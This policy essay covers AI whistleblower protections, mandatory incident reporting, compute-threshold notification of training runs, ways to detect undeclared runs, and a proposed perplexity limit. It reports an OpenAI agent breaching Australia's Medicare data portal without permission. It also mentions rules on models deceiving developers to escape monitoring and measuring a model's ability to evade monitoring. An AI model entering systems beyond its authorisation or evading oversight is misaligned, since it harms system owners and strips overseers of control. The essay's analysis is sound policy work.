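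Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to one phrase. The bill would cover a danger only if the company had shown a "failure to appropriately respond" to it. The whistleblower would have to prove both the danger and the poor response, and the company could point to any response, however feeble, in its defence. No other federal whistleblower law has such a test. The test might encourage companies to fix problems early, but a person deciding whether to report can't know what a court will call appropriate.

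The bill also doesn't cover breaches of state law, so an employee who told a federal agency that a company had violated SB 53 would have to rely on California law for protection. The bill seems to leave out many outside evaluators too, because they often test a model under a partnership with the company instead of a paid contract.

Narrow definitions have left whistleblowers unprotected before. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 to protect people who report fraud at public companies. Grassley and another senator later complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the person worked for a subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries.

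Two other gaps matter particularly in AI. Much of a researcher's pay may be in unvested shares, and courts disagree about whether a dismissed employee can recover them. Many researchers also hold work visas, and the bill doesn't explicitly forbid an employer from threatening their immigration status.

*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office, lists 22 groups that signed a letter backing the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to act.

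### What happens after a report arrives

A protected report does little good if the recipient can't evaluate it. When He Jiankui claimed that a hospital had approved his experiment, an official could have checked with the hospital. A claim that a model can help someone build a biological weapon takes much longer to check, because officials would need access to the model, specialists in both AI and biology, and time to run tests.

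Ganz and Koch cite a survey of employees at leading AI companies by AIWI, a whistleblower group that Koch founded. Every respondent was "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch don't say how many people responded or how AIWI found them. Even a small sample would be informative if it were random. If half of all staff were confident, the chance that ten people picked at random would all lack confidence is about 1 in 1,000. But people who answer a whistleblower group's survey are probably more distrustful than their colleagues, so the result may not hold for AI staff in general.

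California's capacity may improve, since its Attorney General's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert. A greater problem is that no one is clearly required to act on a report. The Attorney General must refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation, but LawAI finds no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law, and no federal agency with established authority over such risks. By contrast, a university that receives a credible allegation of faked data must open an inquiry.

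| | US research misconduct rules | California's SB 53 | EU rules on AI | Proposed federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Complainants and witnesses acting in good faith | All employees for violations; safety staff for lawful dangers | People who learn of a breach through work, including contractors | Current and former employees; independent contractors |
| What they can report | Fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in research linked to the Public Health Service | Violations of law; catastrophic risks | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law; security weaknesses; substantial dangers, if the company responded badly |
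| Recipient | The institution or HHS | Attorney General, a federal authority, some managers and colleagues | Employer's channel, national authority or AI Office | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
| Expertise | Integrity officers and scientists | Company safety staff; state expertise is only starting to develop | A specialist AI office | Depends on the recipient |
| Duty to investigate | The institution must assess the allegation and open an inquiry if it qualifies | The state must refer hotline calls; no clear duty beyond that for lawful dangers | National authorities must follow up and normally reply within three months | None |
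| Remedy for retaliation | Reasonable efforts to restore the person's position | Court orders and legal costs; damages uncertain | Compensation and interim relief through national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

Bills now before Congress could create a more capable recipient for whistleblowers' reports. Hashim and colleagues describe three that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would largely formalise what the Trump administration already does. If a company released a model without that approval, an AI whistleblower would have a specific violation to report.

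For now, most reports probably start inside the company, and outsiders know little about how companies handle them. OpenAI published its policy for raising concerns in 2024. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found in its *AI Safety Index* that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Other developers may have published theirs since. SB 53 makes companies tell their employees about their rights but doesn't make them publish their internal procedures. Publishing the procedures would take little effort and would let researchers compare them when choosing between job offers.

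### Incidents that companies must report themselves

Reporting is less risky for an employee when the law already requires the company to report. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An employee who reasonably believes that the company missed a deadline can report that as an ordinary violation of law, without showing any catastrophic risk.

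From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's maximum fine is also $1 million per violation, but its penalty clause mentions only large developers. A smaller frontier developer there must report incidents but faces no stated fine for failing to.

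These deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the definition. In California, a company must report a theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model only if the incident causes death or injury. The company must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases such a risk.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that uses a computer on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

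The delay was at least two months, more than four times California's limit, but that limit probably didn't apply. The breach's effects were minor, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so California would have required a report only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a sufficiently dangerous way. Even then, the report would have gone to a California office, which may share reports with the US federal government and state agencies but has no duty to warn a foreign government. New York's deadline is shorter, but it will apply to a similar case only if the incident meets that state's definition.

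An OpenAI employee who knew about the breach in June would also have had trouble reporting it safely. SB 53's list of protected disclosures doesn't include reports to the Australian government. The employee might have told California's Attorney General that the agent had broken a law on computer access, but would have needed to work out that a model's behaviour during ordinary operation could be a crime, and who would have committed it.

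A better rule would require companies to notify anyone whose systems their models enter without permission. The notice would be due within a few days, regardless of the damage. Companies could follow this rule without estimating the risk of a catastrophe, and victims need the information to check what the model saw or changed.

Much of what companies report will stay private. California's public records law exempts both incident reports and whistleblowers' reports. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual summary of incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from covered employees. Those summaries should at least show whether anyone is using the channels.

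### What insiders have done so far

It is hard to find a documented case in which an employee reported a dangerous AI model to a government and officials investigated. Most publicly known cases involve people who resigned or went to the press.

The clearest effect came from a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, the resignation largely motivated an AI safety bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were negotiating in September 2026. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill within a week. The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall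 out in Senate*).

*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought that AI's power was outgrowing human control dangerously fast. Neither SB 53's new section nor the federal bill would protect a disclosure to a reporter.

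People may choose publicity because it works, as it did in He Jiankui's case, or because they don't trust the official channels. But someone who resigns to speak publicly can no longer see what the company does next, and an anonymous source can't hand over test results without risking exposure. Reporters can't test an unreleased model, so the public learns that insiders are worried but not whether they are right.

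Retaliation can be hard to establish, as one dispute shows. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53's provision on catastrophic risk probably wouldn't have covered her objections as described, because its list doesn't include harm to children from a consumer product. She would have needed to show that she had reported a breach of some other law. The federal bill might have covered her objections if she could show a substantial and specific danger that the company had failed to deal with.

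Even some groups that want strong AI laws treat whistleblower protection as secondary. In September 2026, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" from that summer in a letter to the Senate. The coalition asked for binding safety standards and independent audits as the minimum, and listed whistleblower protections among other measures that deserved attention. That order makes some sense, because once a safety standard is binding, an employee who sees the company ignore it can report a violation, and many existing laws already protect such reports.

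## Notifying governments of large AI training runs

Incident reports and whistleblowers can warn officials about a dangerous model only after it has been built. Some governments have tried to get earlier warning by requiring developers to declare large training runs, much as drug companies register trials. A training run is the computation that produces a model from data. Officials can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the rules use the amount of computation as a rough guide to how capable it will be. They apply to runs above a compute threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP (single arithmetic steps).

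### What each rule registers

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, passes 10^25 FLOP in training, or when the company learns that it will. The current text of the rule, on the Commission's *Article 52* page, gives the company at most two weeks from either event. The company can argue in its notice that the model isn't among the most advanced and so doesn't pose a systemic risk, but the Act's safety duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission must publish a list of the models that pose systemic risks, leaving out trade secrets.

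The duty covers only models that a company places on the EU market, wherever it trains them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* includes models a company uses internally if a service for customers depends on them. But the Act's definition excludes models used only for research and development before any release, so a company could probably train a very large model purely to speed up its own research without notifying the Commission.

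President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to registering training runs themselves. Companies had to inform the federal government "on an ongoing basis" about planned and current training runs using more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. They also had to report how they protected the models, what their safety tests found, and where their largest computing clusters were. The order didn't require the government to publish any of this. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports covering runs planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department issued a final rule.

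California's SB 53 uses its training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP only to decide which companies it covers. It doesn't require a company to tell anyone that it has started a run that large. According to a guide by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, large developers must send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Those summaries might reveal a powerful unreleased model, but only after staff have started using it.

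New York will register large developers from January 2027, and the trade site The Paypers reports that registration has already opened. From the same date, Illinois will similarly require a large developer to file a disclosure statement, renew it every year and pay a share of the administrative costs before it can operate a frontier model in the state. The penalty for operating without a disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a thousandth of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large".

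| Rule | What it registers | When the authority hears | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The model, above 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of passing the threshold or foreseeing it | A list of models, without trade secrets |
| US order, 2023–2025 | The run, above 10^26 FLOP, and large computing clusters | While the company plans and carries out the run | No publication required |
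| California, from 2026 | Nothing | No notice of a run; quarterly risk summaries from large developers | Safety frameworks and reports on released models |
| New York, from 2027 | The company, if large | When the company registers | Safety frameworks and reports on released models |
| Illinois, from 2027 | The company, if large | When it files its yearly statement | Reports on released models; frameworks and audit summaries from 2028 |

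Without a register, outsiders can't reliably tell which companies a law covers. LawAI's January count of publicly known frontier developers included only OpenAI and xAI. METR's guide, last updated in July, also lists Google and Anthropic among the companies covered by the new laws. The two sources may not conflict, since a company can pass the 10^26 FLOP threshold without announcing it. A company that publishes a safety framework under SB 53 in effect identifies itself as covered. A company that publishes nothing may be below the threshold or breaking the law, just as a trial with no registry entry may be exempt or breaking the rules.

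Employees can also be unsure whether SB 53 protects them, since someone who tests models for biological risks may not know how many FLOP were used to train them. A public list of covered companies would settle this without revealing anything about a particular run.

### A worked example

For many language models, a simple formula gives the training computation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

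Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, but some designs use only a portion of them.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta reported a similar figure for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, so a run of this size is no longer unusual.

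The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a second method of estimating training compute, which multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. About 13,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each running at half its peak of 989 trillion operations a second, deliver 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, the example run takes 65 days. It passes the EU threshold after about 18 days but ends before reaching California's, which would take 181 days.

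When the Commission hears of the run depends on when the company knew how big it would be. Companies allocate computing resources before training starts, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total beforehand and notify the Commission within two weeks if it exceeds the threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

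| Time | What happens | What the Commission could know |
|---|---|---|
| A month before the start | The company settles on 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Notice is due two weeks before training begins |
| Day 0 | Training begins | If the company made its estimate only today, notice is due by day 14 |
| Day 18 | The run passes 10^25 FLOP | The model now counts as posing systemic risk, and the safety duties apply |
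| Day 32 | | Last date for a company that hadn't seen the threshold coming |
| Day 65 | The main run ends; further training may follow | Nothing more unless it asks |
| Before release in the EU | The company finishes its risk assessment | A report on the model's design, abilities and risks, if the company has signed the EU's code of practice |

An early notice contains little beyond the estimated computation, which the Commission expects to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the company reached that estimate. An official would learn that a company is training a model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but not necessarily where, on what data, or what the company would do if the model turned out to be dangerous. A trial registry entry includes far more, and the Commission could ask for comparable details of a training run, such as the start date, the tests planned during training and the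 results that would make the company stop.

The estimate can also be wrong by up to 30 percent. This makes no difference in the example, but a company that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP might use 1.04 × 10^25. Under the guidelines, companies below the threshold should therefore keep monitoring their compute use throughout the model's life.

### How it compares with registering a trial

On the Commission's reading, an AI company often has to give notice before training starts, much as the journal editors' rule requires for trials. The legal deadline, two weeks after the threshold, is also shorter than the 21 days that American law allows for registering a trial. Late notice does less harm in AI, because most people encounter a model only after its release, whereas a trial participant has already had the injection by the time a late notice arrives. There are exceptions, and *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网,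 2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flaws in the tasks it uses for training contributed to some recent incidents.

Clinical trial registries are far more open than the notices that AI companies send to the European Commission. Regalado found He Jiankui's experiment because anyone could read its registry entry, but a reporter can't search the companies' notices. The Commission's published list of models won't help much either if a model appears on it only after training. The Commission could publish the company's name and the month of each notice without revealing much to rivals, although even the fact that a large run is under way can be commercially sensitive.

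Neither kind of registration grants permission. A trial still needs an ethics committee's approval, but a training run needs no equivalent, so a company can start training the day after it notifies the Commission. If the Commission is worried about a model, its main leverage comes when the company releases it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test the model, require the company to reduce risks, and have the model restricted or withdrawn from the market.

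The power to test models is an advantage over trial registries, but it does little to verify the notice itself, because testing a finished model for its capabilities doesn't reveal how many FLOP went into training it. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, but METR notes that auditors will check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe.

The EU's penalties are much larger too. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of €300 million. If a company never gave notice, the Commission can also classify the model on its own initiative, and the safety duties then apply from the moment the model passed the threshold. But the Commission says its first choice is private "technical compliance dialogues", much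 as the FDA relies on reminders about missing trial results. The EU has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to say whether it will impose fines more readily than the FDA.

### How an undeclared run might come to light

A company with something to hide may not notify anyone, just as Halford registered nothing. But a run above 10^25 FLOP is harder to hide than experiments in hotel rooms like Halford's, because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres. Some, such as satellite images, customs data and energy monitoring, need no cooperation from the suspect. Others depend on inspections or on changes to the chips.

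Chip sales are the natural place to start, because so few companies make the most advanced chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes tracking these chips from the factory so that nobody can secretly collect enough for a large run. This would work best against a newcomer. A leading developer already owns far more than 13,000 chips for legitimate reasons, so its purchases don't show whether it has declared all its runs.

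For such companies, Shavit suggests having each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it is training. The developer would keep records of every large run, and an inspector could repeat small parts of the training to check that the recorded process produces the snapshots. A secret run would leave snapshots that match no declared model. Chipmakers would have to build in the feature and developers would have to admit inspectors, and neither has much reason to agree unless a law or treaty requires it.

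Cloud companies could identify developers who rent their chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies keep records on their largest customers and help governments verify what those customers report. The example run would use about 20 million chip-hours, which would cost around $40 million at $2 an hour. A cloud company would notice an order that large. The customer could split the work between several providers, though this makes training slower and more awkward. Cloud records also miss developers with their own data centres.

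Power use is a weaker clue. With servers and cooling, 13,000 H100 chips might draw 15 to 20 megawatts, a small part of the load at a site that uses hundreds of megawatts. Even when a site is busy, its power use doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. The US order required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips, so the cluster in the example would have been far below the reporting threshold.

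Dozens of engineers might work on a large training run, and they know what the chips are being used for. In the EU, failing to notify is a breach, and any of them can report it through the AI Office's online tool. California doesn't require notice, so an engineer there has no such breach to report. Chip, cloud and power records are therefore most useful when combined with a duty to declare large runs and a channel for reporting breaches. An official who sees an unexplained cluster can ask the company about it, and an employee who knows the answer was false has something definite to report.

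### Whether computation is the right thing to count

Developers keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. If it fell by a factor of three each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take 10^25 in a little over two years. A fixed threshold would then miss some dangerous models. As chips become cheaper, it would also cover more models that are far behind the most advanced ones.

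The EU's rules require the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, and let it classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But adjustment is slow. In October 2025 the Commission's research arm published six studies on regulating general-purpose models, including work on compute thresholds, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). In July 2026 METR still gave the threshold as 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes it as "currently under review".

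A more serious objection is that developers now add much of a model's ability after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training computation when the EU drafted the Act. Since then, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well. They also let models "reason" for longer before answering, which takes no extra training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued early on that this shift undermined laws that assume more capable AI comes from bigger pretraining runs.

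The Commission's counting rules partly address the objection because they cover all computation that contributes to the model's abilities before release. This includes reinforcement learning and the generation of private training data, even data the company discards. If the company generates 100 samples and keeps 10, it must count the computation used for all 100.

Developers can train a small model on the answers of a larger "parent" model, a technique called distillation. The rules don't count the computation used to train the parent towards the smaller model's total. Suppose a company trains a parent with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, uses it only for research, and distils it into a product with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The product is below the threshold, and the parent may fall outside the Act because the company never puts it on the market. The Commission could still classify the product as posing systemic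 risk, but it would first have to find out how capable the product was. Counting the parent in full would catch this case, but it would also burden small companies that distil somebody else's model. A fairer rule would count the parent only when the same company trained both.

One argument for thresholds is that computation is one of the few things a developer can calculate before training begins. The Commission concedes that it is "an imperfect proxy" but thinks it the most suitable measure at present. An imperfect measure may be good enough for deciding who should send a short notice, since an unnecessary notice is a small burden, but it is a poorer basis for deciding which models are safe.

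### Trade secrets and the regulator's ability to respond

Companies worry that reporting their training plans will help competitors. A FLOP estimate shows roughly how much a developer is investing, and the training date shows when a new model might appear. The EU reduces this risk by keeping notices confidential and asking for few details, so the objection is much stronger against public registration than against notifying a regulator.

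Companies guard this kind of information closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined, with unusual access, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it might help other developers. An outside body can evidently review secret information without making it public, but readers then have to trust the body's judgement, as they do when a university investigates misconduct in private.

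Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published voluntarily in September 2026, gave figures on how the company divides its computing resources, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how much of its research AI performs. The public learns more from these figures than it would from an EU notice. But companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer information, and those that do can choose what to disclose and stop at any time.

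Regulators may also lack the staff to do anything useful with a notice, since judging whether a half-trained model will be dangerous takes specialists and access to the model. The Commission had a year between the duties taking effect and its enforcement powers starting, and says it used the time to build the necessary structures and skills. A low threshold makes the problem worse by bringing in many ordinary models. Even so, a regulator that knows in April about a model due in September can line up evaluators. The EU's code recommends giving outside evaluators at least 20 working days with a model before release, which is easier to arrange with a few months' warning.

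### The perplexity proposal

In late 2026, leading developers began to discuss limits based on a measure of what a model has learned. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that they compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures even though this helps competitors.

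To calculate perplexity, a developer takes the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages over all *n* tokens:

loss = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ), and perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its loss is about 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower loss. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would agree not to cross a set limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for example by finding a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called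 for agreed limits, with safeguards before each further step.

If a developer finds a way for a model to learn more from the same computation, the model's perplexity falls but its FLOP count stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who, for this reason, considers perplexity a much better basis than computation alone, though perhaps still not the right one.

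Loss is harder to compare between companies because developers split text into tokens differently, and splitting the same text into more tokens makes each one easier to predict. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. If one company's tokenizer produces 30 percent more tokens from the same text, its model's loss per token will be 23 percent lower even when the model predicts the text equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of this difference if everyone used the same test text.

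Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but set out three drawbacks. The first is that loss ignores everything a model learns after pretraining. 凤凰网, which summarises the argument, gives the scores of four OpenAI models on a general index of capability:

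| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same comparison between GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses, and attributes much of the 22-point gap between them to reinforcement learning.

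The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a developer could make its model's loss look worse while keeping the model almost as useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) raise the same problem in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, though worse than other ways of slowing development.

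The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. There is some evidence on how much progress would continue under the limit. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight models with a constant perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a likely range of 35 to 75 percent. If this held for the leading companies, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It may well not hold, since companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

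Besides loss, Kaplan wants developers to track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These three are closer to the actual dangers. But nobody can measure them before training, and developers can only forecast loss until the run is under way, so none of these measures can replace computation as the trigger for an early notice.

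A regulator could ask for each measure when it becomes available. In the example, the company would declare 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and its expected loss before day 0. It would report the actual loss on day 65 and the results of capability tests after reinforcement learning. The guidelines already call for forecast test results from companies that dispute their model's classification, so this would extend an existing practice. If the finished model did much better than its loss suggested, the regulator would have a specific reason to ask what the company had done since day 65.
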